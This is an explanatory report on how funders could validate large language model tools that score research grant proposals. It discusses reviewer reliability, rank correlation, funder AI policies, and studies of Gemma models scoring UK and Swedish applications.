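# Validating AI tools that score research proposals: evidence, audit trails and human override

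## How research proposals are judged and where AI tools come in

Public agencies and charities award much of the world's research money through competitions. Researchers write proposals, other experts read and score them, and the funder pays for as many of the best as its budget allows. Some funders now test or use artificial intelligence to help judge proposals, mostly large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. These tools can screen out weak proposals, score proposals as an extra reviewer would, or rank them. Validating a tool means collecting evidence that its output is good enough for the decision it informs, and the standard it must meet depends on where in the competition the funder uses it.

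### From submission to funding decision

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for Britain's seven research councils and its innovation agency, Innovate UK, runs a fairly typical process. Suppose an engineer applies with an idea of her own, in what UKRI calls applicant-led mode. Staff first check that the application is eligible and complete. Then, as UKRI's *How we make decisions* sets out, experts from Britain and abroad review it before a panel meets. (Where UKRI has chosen the topic itself, a panel usually does the whole job.)

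Each reviewer gives the proposal a whole-number score from 1 to 6. In UKRI's *Overall Assessment*, guidance for a fellowship scheme on an older application system, a 1 means the proposal is scientifically or technically flawed, and a 3 means it meets every criterion but has clear weaknesses. Reviewers judge the proposal against the published criteria. STFC's *Review and assessment of proposals*, guidance from the research council for physics and astronomy facilities, says they should not normally compare it with competing proposals. The engineer then sees the reviewers' comments and may answer them.

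Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, describe how reviewers' scores are used. They obtained 2,267 proposals from four UKRI competitions held in 2023, most with between two and six reviewer scores. Proposals with a low average went no further. For the rest, panel members read the application and its reviews and gave a "prescore" from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. Some panels use prescores to drop more proposals without discussing them. The panel then meets, agrees a final score for each remaining proposal and ranks them all, without knowing how many will be funded.

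The Medical Research Council's ten-point scale, set out in *Peer review panel scoring and definitions*, defines 10 as exceptional, 8 as excellent and 6 as good with some clear weaknesses. Ties are common enough to need a rule, and the Natural Environment Research Council's *What happens after you submit your application* provides for either a further ranking by the panel or a partly random draw.

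The result depends on two kinds of human judgement. A reviewer scores one proposal in isolation, while a panel member compares many and can see the reviewers' opinions. In the four competitions that Thelwall and colleagues studied, the average reviewer score was between 4.1 and 4.4 out of 6, and most proposals scored within about a point of it. The funding cutoff therefore tends to fall among proposals with similar reviewer scores, where a small error can decide whether one is funded.

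### More applications, less money

Applications to 12 funders in six countries rose by 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, a Research on Research Institute (RoRI) summary of work by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon. The rise was only 17% by 2024, so applications grew by about a third in the final year. Rees and Wilsdon think AI writing tools account for a significant part of the increase because it began soon after ChatGPT appeared, but other things also changed during that time.

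The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research across the EU, shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Its latest call for early-career researchers closed in October 2026 with 7,710 proposals, up 60% in a year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). The ERC expects to fund 373 of them, fewer than one in 20. But it had also extended the eligibility limit from seven to ten years past the doctorate, and Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) reports that this made thousands more researchers eligible. The budget fell at the same time, from €705 million to €594 million.

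The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had more than 35,000 applications under review for a single funding round, with more still to come, when it issued *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) in September. The previous record was 33,640. Most NIH panels now discuss only 30 to 35% of applications, down from the usual half or so.

UKRI's own figures give less support to the idea that AI is driving a surge in applications. Its *Statistical Publication* counts 24,172 applications in the year to March 2026, 35% more than six years earlier. But the number UKRI assessed for funding fell by 32% in two years, to 19,082. The share that won money dropped from 27% to 19% because awards fell even faster, to 3,567, which UKRI attributes largely to its own spending decisions. An AI tool can reduce the cost of reviewing, but it cannot reverse a drop in the success rate caused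 by a smaller budget.

Speed is the more direct motive in Britain. UKRI took a median of 195 days to process an applicant-led bid in 2025–26 and wants to reach 90 by 2031, as reported in Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). In September 2026 UKRI announced eight measures, to start in October. Most do not involve AI at all:

- limits on bids where it expects high demand
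- fewer, larger grants for government priorities
- more freedom for programme directors to choose how they assess
- interviews for higher-risk awards
- wider use of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals
- a trial of scoring that weighs excellence against a call's strategic aims
- a test of early triage by UKRI staff, including outright rejection
- an exploration of AI-assisted assessment

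People, rather than software, do the triage on this list. The AI measure begins with a retrospective trial in which UKRI will run AI on past applications and compare its conclusions with the panels' decisions. No current applicant's grant depends on the outcome. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, attributes the package to tighter finances and a longer campaign against research bureaucracy, as well as to AI-assisted bids.

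### Language models, prompts and rank correlation

An LLM is an AI system that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage or answer a written instruction, called a prompt. To score a proposal, a funder gives the model a prompt containing the assessment criteria and the scale, followed by the proposal. The model returns a score, often with reasons. Most LLMs choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a 4 one time and a 5 the next.

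Thelwall and colleagues printed their prompts in full. They told the model to act as an expert academic reviewer and listed UKRI's questions about whether the work is timely, the method is feasible and the team has the right skills. They wrote a long and a short version of these instructions and sent each with five slightly different wordings of the request. This gave ten scores per proposal for the main model, which they averaged. Averaging recovers some information that is lost in a single whole-number score. For example, four scores of 4 and one of 5 average 4.2, which suggests the proposal may be slightly better than one that scores 4 every time.

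They then needed a way to compare the model's scores with the experts'. Raw scores were no use, because every model they tried gave higher average marks than the human reviewers did. A marker who is generous to everyone can still put the candidates in the right order, so they compared the orders. Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match, on a scale from 1 (identical) through 0 (no relation) to -1 (exactly reversed). The usual version is Spearman's rho. Here is an invented case with five proposals:

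| Proposal | Experts' rank | AI tool's rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 14. With *n* proposals and no ties, rho is 1 − (6 × that sum) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), which here is 1 − 84/120, or 0.3. We can also compare the proposals in the table two at a time. The tool puts six of the ten possible pairs in the same order as the experts do, while random ordering would match five on average.

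The best model in the study by Thelwall and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 27B, reached an average rho of 0.26 with the reviewers' mean scores and agreed with them on 57 to 61% of pairs. Gemma 3 27B is small by the standards of late 2026, so these results don't show how well the strongest current models would do. The team used models of this size because UKRI required the confidential proposals to stay on a secure system cut off from the internet.

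A single rho also doesn't show where the disagreements fall. Suppose the funder in the example can afford two grants. The experts would choose A and B, while the tool would choose C and A. If the funder uses the tool only to discard the bottom proposal, it loses D, which the experts would not have funded. If it discards the bottom two, it also loses B, the experts' second choice. The ranking and the rho of 0.3 are the same in all three cases.

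### What a tool could do, and what would count as evidence

Triage, an early screening that decides which proposals go on to full expert review, is the role in which AI tools could save the most, but also the one in which mistakes are hardest to see, because no reviewer reads the proposals the tool rejects. A funder therefore needs to know how many proposals the tool would reject that full review would have advanced, which overall correlation doesn't show. The funder can find this out only by sending some of the rejected proposals through full review anyway. The Spanish "la Caixa" Foundation, which already uses language models for triage, has people check the proposals that the models flag.

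A tool can also replace one reviewer. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes a project at the Open University, funded by UKRI with about £200,000, that is testing this role among others. The tool should be compared with the human it would replace, and human reviewers often disagree with one another. But even if a tool matched a typical reviewer on average, it would read every proposal in the competition and repeat the same mistake throughout, whereas human reviewers and their quirks change from proposal to proposal. So the evidence has to cover what the panel decides when the tool's score is included, and whether the tool's errors are all in the same direction.

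The Open University team is also testing the model as a "meta-reviewer" that condenses the reviewers' opinions for the panel. These summaries need to be tested for faithfulness to the reviews rather than for rank correlation, because they contain no ranking. If two reviewers are enthusiastic and a third notices that the sample is too small to detect the effect, a fluent summary that omits the third reviewer's point could lead the panel to fund a proposal it should have rejected. Someone has to check the summaries against the original reviews for omissions and inventions, and then test whether panels that read summaries decide differently from panels that read the reviews.

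Scoring by criterion, with separate marks for originality, method and so on, is more transparent than one overall number only if each mark responds to its own criterion and not to a general impression of quality. A simple test is to change only the budget of a proposal and see which marks change. The tool also needs the text relevant to each criterion. Thelwall and colleagues received only the sections on vision and approach, but kept the criteria on team, ethics and costs in their prompts so that the task would resemble the reviewers'. That is defensible for an overall score, but separate marks for team, ethics and costs would have been based on very little relevant text.

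Finally, a tool can compare proposals in pairs. The model picks the better of two proposals, and a statistical procedure turns many such choices into a ranking. This is closer to what a panel does than to what a reviewer does. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five proposals to 124,750 for five hundred, so a funder would run only a sample. The funder would need to know whether the choice changes when the two proposals swap places in the prompt, whether the model picks A over B, B over C and then C over A, and, most importantly, how reliable the ranking is around the funding line.

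The strength of evidence needed also depends on what the tool replaces. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that an LLM might replace the lottery where a funder already uses one, or decide very small grants for which expert time would cost too much. A tool whose scores correlate even weakly with expert opinion improves on a random draw, provided it does not introduce a bias that the draw lacked. Rees and Wilsdon go further, proposing that funders use AI to profile applicants and check the claims in a proposal against the applicant's record. They concede that such a system could steer still more money to people who have already received plenty.

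### What funders allow

Most funders prohibit AI in scientific triage, though several use it for administrative jobs such as matching applications to assessors. DORA, an international initiative for fairer research assessment, found this in March 2026 when it brought together more than 40 representatives, mainly of funding organisations. The published rules mostly concern what reviewers may do on their own computers, and are based on two separate objections.

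One concern is confidentiality. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bars the agency's reviewers from using LLMs to analyse applications or write critiques, on the ground that nobody can guarantee where the text ends up. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has a narrower rule. Its *Notice to Research Community* (2023) bars reviewers from uploading any part of a proposal to AI tools that the agency has not approved, though it might approve some later.

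The other objection is that judging is the reviewer's own job. ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) calls this "non-delegation": reviewers may not use AI to assess a proposal's merit, or to summarise it so that they can avoid reading it in full. It also rules out AI-generated draft evaluations. Under an Australian Research Council policy that took effect on 28 April 2026, assessors may use AI to improve the grammar, spelling, formatting and readability of a review they have drafted, but not to help form an opinion. The council will discard an assessment if it suspects improper use (ARC, 2026). UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* currently allows assessors to use AI only to polish language, without entering any text from the application. A secure in-house model would answer the confidentiality objection but not the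 objection to delegating judgement.

ARPA-H, a US government agency for ambitious health research, is piloting such a secure system. According to its *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews*, LLMs organise, summarise and pick out key information from the short outlines that applicants submit to one of its programmes, while human experts make all evaluations and decisions. ARPA-H's *Use of AI tools in ADVOCATE proposal reviews* announces the same pilot for a programme on heart disease. The ERC would call it a breach if an ARPA-H reviewer read the summary and skipped the outline. At least one UK funder has gone further and used "AI triage" to reject proposals, to the dismay of researchers, according to a *Science* report in the press list of University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*

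Nobody knows how well reviewers keep to these rules. The Australian Research Council relies on asking them, and funders at the DORA meetings pointed out that everyday office software now includes AI features, so even an honest reviewer may be unsure what to declare. At the end of October 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the European Commission to keep better records of how its outside experts use AI when they evaluate projects for EU money (*Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation*, 2026).

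## What an AI score should be compared with

UKRI's planned trial will compare an AI tool's conclusions with panels' decisions on the same applications. Where they differ, the comparison alone can't show whether the tool or the panel is wrong. A funder therefore needs to know how good a judgement or outcome is as a benchmark before it interprets a match or mismatch with the AI score.

### Validity belongs to a use

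Educational testers have long had the same difficulty, because nobody can observe a pupil's true ability directly. Their profession's main guidance, the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of the scores for a proposed use, so no test is valid in itself. An arithmetic test may work well for finding children who need extra help but poorly for choosing engineering students. Similarly, an AI score might be valid for setting aside hopeless proposals but not for choosing between two good ones.

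Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational measurement, turned this idea into a procedure. The tester writes out each step of reasoning that leads from a performance to a decision, and then looks for evidence on every step, especially the doubtful ones. For an AI tool that scores proposals, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Scoring: the tool applied the published criteria, and did not simply reward length or polish.
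2. Generalisation: it would give about the same score on another run.
3. Extrapolation: the score tracks something outside the tool, such as expert judgement or scientific merit.
4. Decision: acting on the score leads to funding decisions at least as good as those the funder makes now.

A correlation with reviewers' scores is evidence for the third step. It doesn't settle the fourth, because the AI and the reviewers may disagree about the proposals right at the funding line.

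Reliability is the narrower question of how far repeated or independent scorings of the same proposals agree. Validity requires reliability, because a score that changes at random can't support any decision, but reliability is not enough. A program that scored proposals by word count would be perfectly reliable but wouldn't measure their quality. Human reviewers may do something similar. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, found that reviewers of NIH applications agreed best on the quality of the investigator. They suspect this is because reviewers can count an applicant's publications and past grants, which makes scores consistent whether or not the counts predict good research.

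### How far reviewers agree

The most pessimistic result comes from *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018). They reproduced the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. According to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), the University of Wisconsin–Madison's account of the work, individual reviewers were consistent with themselves, but one might penalize an application far more for three weaknesses than another would.

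Forscher and colleagues had a larger sample, with 412 reviewers and 48 applications, and each application received about 26 reviews. They estimated that the average of three reviewers' overall scores has a reliability of 0.2, on a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect consistency), and that it would take 12 reviewers to reach even 0.5.

Both experiments had to use applications that eventually won funding, some in an earlier version that NIH had turned down, because NIH publishes details only of projects it has funded. The samples therefore lacked the truly weak proposals. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals, so removing the weak ones lowers it even when reviewers are just as careful. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites a reanalysis of two funders' full range of applications, which put the reliability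 of averaged scores at about 0.6.

Complete competitions are therefore a better guide. Jerrim and de Vries (2020), in *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?*, analysed 15,047 reviews of 4,144 proposals to Britain's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). Scores from two reviewers of the same proposal correlated at only about 0.2, and differences between reviewers of the same proposal accounted for 83% of the variation in scores. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging the scores of the three to five reviewers a proposal typically received raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65, but the funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per proposal to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

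Reviewers can give similar scores and still have low reliability. At the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, reviewers' scores typically differed from the average by only about half a point on a seven-point scale, the smallest gap of the four funders. Dam also had the lowest reliability, because its scores were so close together that half a point could move a proposal a long way up or down the ranking. This matters when interpreting more favourable results, such as the very high agreement that *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports for an EU fellowship programme, where scores were generally high.

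Reviewers agree more often about which proposals not to fund than about which to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable in 81 to 82% of cases for the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35% for the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap arises because two low scores can be far apart and still both fall below a high funding threshold, and the reviewers' actual scores differed more for the poorer applications. But triage depends on agreement about fundability, so past reviews are a more reliable comparison for a tool that rejects the weakest proposals than for one that ranks the best.

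A funder would gain little by correcting human scores for harsh and generous markers before comparing an AI's scores with them. Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that this would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Stable habits of individual reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, while most of it was specific to the application or to the way a particular reviewer read it. Choosing more expert reviewers wouldn't help either. Reviews by specialists showed about 15% more disagreement, perhaps because specialists notice more to argue about.

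Excluding reviewers nominated by applicants from the average human score does look worthwhile. Applicants to the ESRC could nominate some of their own reviewers, and 59% of those nominees gave the top mark, against 17% of independent reviewers. Jerrim and de Vries found a correlation of only 0.07 between the two groups' scores. A funder that includes nominated reviewers in the average will penalise an AI tool for not reproducing their favouritism.

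### The ceiling that noisy reviewers set

Because reviewers disagree, even a perfect tool could not match their average score exactly. We can roughly estimate the limit from the correlation of 0.24 between single reviewers that Thelwall and colleagues measured in their four UKRI competitions.

Suppose each reviewer's score has two parts, one reflecting what reviewers in general see in the proposal and the other an error specific to that reviewer. Set the variance of one reviewer's scores at 1. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, the shared part has a variance of 0.24 and the error has a variance of 0.76. Averaging three reviewers' scores leaves the shared variance unchanged but reduces the error variance to a third, about 0.253, because the errors partly cancel. The reliability of the average is then 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.253), or about 0.49.

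The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula. For *k* reviewers who correlate with one another at *r*, the reliability *R* of their average is

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If an AI tool measured the shared part without error, its correlation with the reviewers' average would be the square root of *R*. For three reviewers, that is √0.49, or about 0.70. The last column of the table gives this ceiling for other numbers of reviewers, assuming *r* = 0.24.

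| Reviewers averaged | Reliability of their average | Correlation a perfect tool would reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Three reviewers is a realistic number because the ESRC typically seeks three reviews for each application, according to its guidance page *Peer review process*. A tool that correlated at 0.35 with the average of three reviewers would reach half the ceiling, a much better result than the raw figure suggests.

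The same reasoning gives a human benchmark for the tool. A fourth reviewer, no better or worse than the first three, would correlate with their average at √(0.24 × 0.49), or about 0.34. The average of three new reviewers would correlate with the average of the first three at 0.49. For a tool meant to replace one reviewer, 0.34 is the fair comparison. The more obvious figure, 0.24, is too low because it is the correlation between two single reviewers, and a reviewer correlates more strongly with an average than with another reviewer.

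These figures rest on the assumption that all reviewers are equally reliable, which nominated reviewers are not. They also treat the 0.24 as an ordinary correlation, although it is a rank correlation. For bell-shaped scores the difference would be only about 0.01, but reviewers who use a six-point scale produce many ties, so the calculation is approximate. The correlation between reviewers also ranged from 0.19 to 0.30 across the four competitions, which puts the ceiling for three reviewers anywhere between about 0.65 and 0.75.

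The assumption most likely to mislead is that reviewers' errors are independent. If most reviewers are too impressed by a famous university, the calculation includes that prejudice in the "shared part", and a tool can approach the ceiling by copying it. The ceiling limits how well a tool can match what reviewers have in common, some of which may have nothing to do with merit. The formula also fails for panel members who have read the same reviews before scoring, because they pick up the same mistakes.

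A tool might also exceed the ceiling, which could be luck in a small sample. In a large one, the funder should check for leakage, meaning that the tool had access to information that gave away the answers, such as the reviewers' comments.

A low correlation can come from a poor tool, noisy review scores or both. A funder can find out which by making the review scores more reliable. For example, it could take 200 past proposals with three reviews each and commission seven more for each. The 1,400 extra reviews would be expensive, but they would raise the highest correlation a tool could be expected to reach from 0.70 to 0.87, making it much easier to tell whether the tool or the reviews caused a mismatch.

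### Whether panels are a better yardstick

Funders normally act on a panel's decision rather than on raw averages. The evidence that discussion improves reliability is weak, so the panel's decision may not be a better benchmark for an AI score than the raw average.

In an experiment with the same kind of NIH applications, *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) gave four panels, with 42 reviewers in all, overlapping sets drawn from 25 applications. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Discussion raised alpha from 0.09 to 0.67 within panels but lowered it from 0.23 to −0.05 between panels, because each panel reached a different consensus.

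The recordings suggest how this happens. In one meeting, three reviewers had each given an application a 4, on a scale where lower is better. The chair remarked that this was a very good score for an application with such serious problems, and all three changed to 5, though another chair might not have objected. The comparison between panels covers only 12 applications, all of which NIH eventually funded, so its exact figures should be given little weight. But Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) reached a similar conclusion with a wider set of proposals. According to Pier and colleagues, that team randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that judged the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland, and found that panel discussion did not make the evaluations more reliable.

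A large panel doesn't remove the luck either. In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) tried to measure the randomness in Australian medical funding. According to Lab Online's *Winning research funding roulette can come down to chance*, the study covered 2,705 proposals from 2009, scored by 45 panels of 7 to 13 members. Graves concluded that chance played a part in many of the decisions, and that applicants often need both a really good proposal and luck.

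Panel decisions have some value even though luck affects them. In a 1981 American experiment, which Jerrim and de Vries describe, a second group of experts re-reviewed 150 applications to the National Science Foundation. About a quarter of the applications would have had a different result, compared with half if the decisions had been coin tosses. A second panel might therefore reverse a quarter of the first panel's decisions, a rate that would alarm most funders if an AI tool produced it.

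This is a problem for retrospective trials like UKRI's, where each past application usually has just one panel decision. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that a single agreed score hides how far panel members differed, and that members may converge because of a forceful colleague or a wish to conform. They say sending the same applications to independent panels would be the most direct test, but usually costs too much. A funder could still do this for a small sample near the funding line, to learn how often panels reach opposite decisions before judging how often the tool's decision differs from a panel's.

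### Judging by what the research achieved

Another option is to compare scores with how projects turned out instead of with opinions. Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested peer-review scores this way in 2015 for NIH's main research grant. Their paper, which has an annotated edition titled *Does peer review choose the best science?*, covers 137,215 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. According to the summary in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, grants that scored one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer later patents. On that evidence, panels can tell better projects from worse ones.

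A reanalysis described in the same article, however, found that nearly all the predictive power came from the top 2% of scores. Between there and the 20th percentile, panels could hardly predict productivity at all. Among all grants in the top 20%, picking by score would identify the more productive of two projects about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. NIH and other agencies typically set the funding cutoff somewhere between the top 10% and the top 20%, so the scores were least informative where they decided who got funded. Even the predictive power at the very top may reflect reputation, because being well known may bring scientists both high scores and many citations.

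The larger difficulty is that a funder sees results only for the proposals it funded. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, for example, examines 227 successful applications to a programme that received 2,063. The other 1,836 have no comparable outcomes. If an AI tool would have chosen some of them instead, citation counts cannot show whether it would have been right. Some rejected applicants find money elsewhere and do the work anyway, but they are unlikely to be typical, so their results would mostly show what determined researchers can do with other funding.

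Outcomes also depend on luck as well as the quality of the proposal. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that was reasonable to fund but that researchers have to abandon because of unexpected side effects. Outcomes take years to appear, so an LLM trained in 2026 may have been trained on papers from the projects funded in a 2018 competition. High scores for the winning proposals would then partly reflect its memory of those papers.

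Outcomes are still useful as a check on reviewers' opinions. If a tool disagrees with reviewers about funded projects and later results tend to match the tool's scores better, the funder has evidence that the tool judged those projects more accurately, which agreement figures can't show. That wouldn't be enough to let the tool reject proposals, though, because false rejections (proposals that the tool screens out but full review would have advanced) have no outcomes to examine.

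### Whether a correct score exists

The right comparison for an AI score depends on what reviewers are trying to measure, which is disputed. Thelwall and colleagues accept that grant scores have no gold standard, but think the best practical substitute is the average opinion of experts in the field, filtered by a panel. They argue that experts have the specialist knowledge to recognise when a new virus or a neglected topic has made a proposal more important. If they are right, disagreement between reviewers is mostly noise around a real quantity, and the remedy is to average more opinions. The ceiling calculation depends on this assumption about disagreement.

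*Is it possible to measure the quality of research applications*, an Uppsala University blog post about the Finnish experiment, offers the simpler explanation that researchers have very different opinions about which research is most urgent. If so, adding reviewers would make the average more stable, but it would be closer to an opinion poll than to a measurement and would depend on whom the funder asked.

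Some researchers conclude that funders should stop ranking the good proposals and use a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak applications and a random draw decides among the rest. Forscher and colleagues suggest this for funders that won't pay for many more reviewers, and the Wisconsin team behind the 2018 experiment also proposed a version. The case for a lottery is strongest if score differences among the remaining applications are noise. Low agreement among reviewers doesn't quite prove that, because reviewers who score proposals one at a time, on a scale designed for all of them, never have to choose directly between two excellent ones. Someone must also still decide the threshold for entering the draw, and a proposal just below it still has no chance of funding.

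If a funder adopts a partial lottery, an AI tool has the simpler task of placing proposals on the correct side of the threshold. The lottery would also provide some of the missing evidence about outcomes. The funder could use the tool to score every proposal in the draw, then later check whether the funded projects with higher scores did better. Because chance alone would determine which of these proposals received money, the result would also apply to the unfunded proposals in the draw, but not to those below the threshold.

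Arguably, the panel also partly decides what merit is. The difference between "exceptional" and "outstanding" on the NIH scale is deliberately vague, and Pier and colleagues argue that panel members work out a shared meaning as they talk. A panel may also have reasons that no single proposal contains, such as keeping a balance between qualitative and quantitative research. A tool that reads proposals one at a time cannot anticipate such choices, and it would be odd to count the mismatch as an error. But an applicant who lost because one panel's discussion went differently from another's could fairly object that this is luck. The objection is weaker where the panel has recorded its reasons and they would make sense to another panel.

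If panels partly create the standard as they work, past scores aren't the right answers for a tool to reproduce. A funder would have to compare panels that use the tool with panels that don't, on the same proposals, and ask people outside both groups which set of decisions was better reasoned.

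## Agreement between AI scores and expert scores

Most validation studies of AI scoring measure how closely a tool's scores match those of experts. Thelwall and colleagues provide the fullest evidence for ordinary grant applications. Their best model agreed with human reviewers slightly less than the reviewers agreed with one another. That conclusion depends on comparing the right figures, because the most obvious comparison makes the model look better than a reviewer.

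### The UK proposals

Thelwall and colleagues tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough guide to its size). The other two, DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B, write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Of the 2,267 proposals, 1,034 went to the ESRC and 1,233 to the EPSRC, its counterpart for engineering and the physical sciences.

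Gemma 3 27B did best when the team averaged its scores over ten differently worded prompts. The reasoning models did worse, but they ran so slowly on UKRI's secure system that they got only five prompts each. These are Gemma's rank correlations, averaged over the four competitions:

| | Reviewers | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma with the experts' average score | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Gemma with single experts | 0.19 | 0.14 |
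| Single experts with one another | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The figure of 57 to 61% of pairs comes from a different rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Without ties, tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Gemma's tau with the average reviewer score ranged from 0.15 to 0.22 across the competitions. A tau of 0.22 means that 61% of pairs match and 39% don't. Choosing between two random proposals by Gemma's score would therefore agree with the reviewers 7 to 11 more times per hundred choices than tossing a coin. Many of those pairs are easy because they set a strong proposal against a weak one, so the advantage is probably smaller among proposals close to the funding line.

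Gemma also used very little of the scale. In the second ESRC competition, its average score was 4.86 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so about two thirds of proposals scored between 4.6 and 5.1. The reviewers' scores averaged 4.09 with a standard deviation of 0.83. If Gemma had given each proposal a single whole number, most would have received a 5, and the ranking would have been mostly ties. The useful information is in the decimals, which is one reason the team averaged so many scores. A funder can stretch Gemma's scores to match the spread of the reviewers' scores, but this leaves the order unchanged and magnifies the errors too.

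### Why single reviewers matter as well as their average

Gemma's 0.26 in the table is a correlation with the average score of three reviewers. The fair benchmark is therefore the 0.34 that a fourth reviewer would reach, not the 0.24 correlation between individual reviewers. On this measure, Gemma agrees with the reviewers less than another human would.

Averaging the human scores helps Gemma just as it would help a fourth reviewer. A score that correlates at 0.186 with single reviewers, who correlate at 0.242 with one another, should correlate with the average of three at

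3 × 0.186 / √(3 + 6 × 0.242) = 0.26.

Thelwall and colleagues found this, so steadier human scores can explain the whole rise from 0.19 to 0.26. Gemma's correlation is about 77% of a reviewer's in both comparisons (0.19 against 0.24, and 0.26 against 0.34).

The same figures give a rough idea of what happens if Gemma replaces one of three reviewers. If reviewers' scores again consist of a shared opinion plus independent errors, the average of three reviewers correlates at 0.70 with the shared opinion, and the average of two at 0.62. Adding Gemma's score to the two, after rescaling it to the same spread, raises the correlation to 0.66, recovering about half of what the funder lost by dropping the third reviewer. That might be reasonable where third reviewers are hard to find, although Gemma's mistakes would affect scores across the whole competition, unlike those of the reviewer it replaced.

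### What distorts the UK figures

Gemma's scores agree much less with panel members' scores (0.14) than panel members' scores agree with one another (0.38). Part of this gap arises because UKRI's panel members had read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, while Gemma was not given them. Two people who read the same three reviews will tend to agree even if neither has an independent view of the proposal. To separate the effect of shared information from that of better judgement, a funder could give the model the reviews too, or ask some panel members to score without them.

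Panel scores also exist only for shortlisted proposals, and leaving out the weak ones usually lowers a correlation. This probably lowered Gemma's correlation, but it applied equally to the panel members, whose scores still correlated with each other at 0.38. Panel members agreed more closely in the two EPSRC competitions (0.51 and 0.49) than in the two ESRC ones (0.23 and 0.30). Gemma's correlations followed the same pattern, at 0.18 and 0.19 for EPSRC and 0.08 and 0.12 for ESRC. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the EPSRC experts provided a more consistent standard to match, but four competitions are too few to distinguish this from a difference between fields.

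The third distortion, which affects both sets of figures, is that Gemma saw only the vision and approach sections. Thelwall and colleagues therefore call their correlations conservative. They are probably right, but evidence from Sweden makes it uncertain how much the missing text would have helped.

### Swedish fellowships from 1994

In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) tested six medium-sized open-weight models on 142 postdoctoral fellowship applications that the Swedish Medical Research Council received in 1994. Researchers can obtain old grant applications under Sweden's law on public access to official documents. Sandström and Thelwall scanned the paper originals, translated the Swedish ones with Gemma, checked the results by hand and removed personal information. The models then scored each application five times, from 0 to 4,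 on its research question, its methods and the applicant's competence.

Gemma 3 27B again did best, with a correlation of 0.33 with the average expert score when given only titles and summaries. With the full text the correlation was 0.24, but the sample is too small to show that the extra text lowered it. A summary rarely shows whether the controls are adequate or the sample is large enough, so Sandström and Thelwall describe the scores as pattern-based guesses rather than evaluations. Models may have learned which topics and methods experts tend to like. Such guesses can still help with sorting, but they are poor evidence that a tool applies the published criteria. Having experts score the summaries alone would be a useful further test, since experts may rely on the same shortcuts.

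The models agreed with one another more (0.34 on average) than with the experts (0.22). Agreement among three models therefore gives a funder little evidence that their scores are right.

When two expert panels scored the same application, their scores correlated at 0.62. Sandström and Thelwall put the AI's agreement at 56% of this, but they apply that figure to Gemma in one place and to the average of all the models in another. Both versions are imprecise because only 26 applications had two panel scores. The confidence interval for the panel correlation runs from 0.32 to 0.81, so Gemma's 0.33 could be anything from 40% of the human figure to all of it. Single reviewers would probably agree with each other less than whole panels do. Close agreement with the panels would also have a drawback, because a well-known 1997 analysis of these applications found that women needed much stronger records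 than men to get the same scores.

### Comparing neutron-beam proposals in pairs

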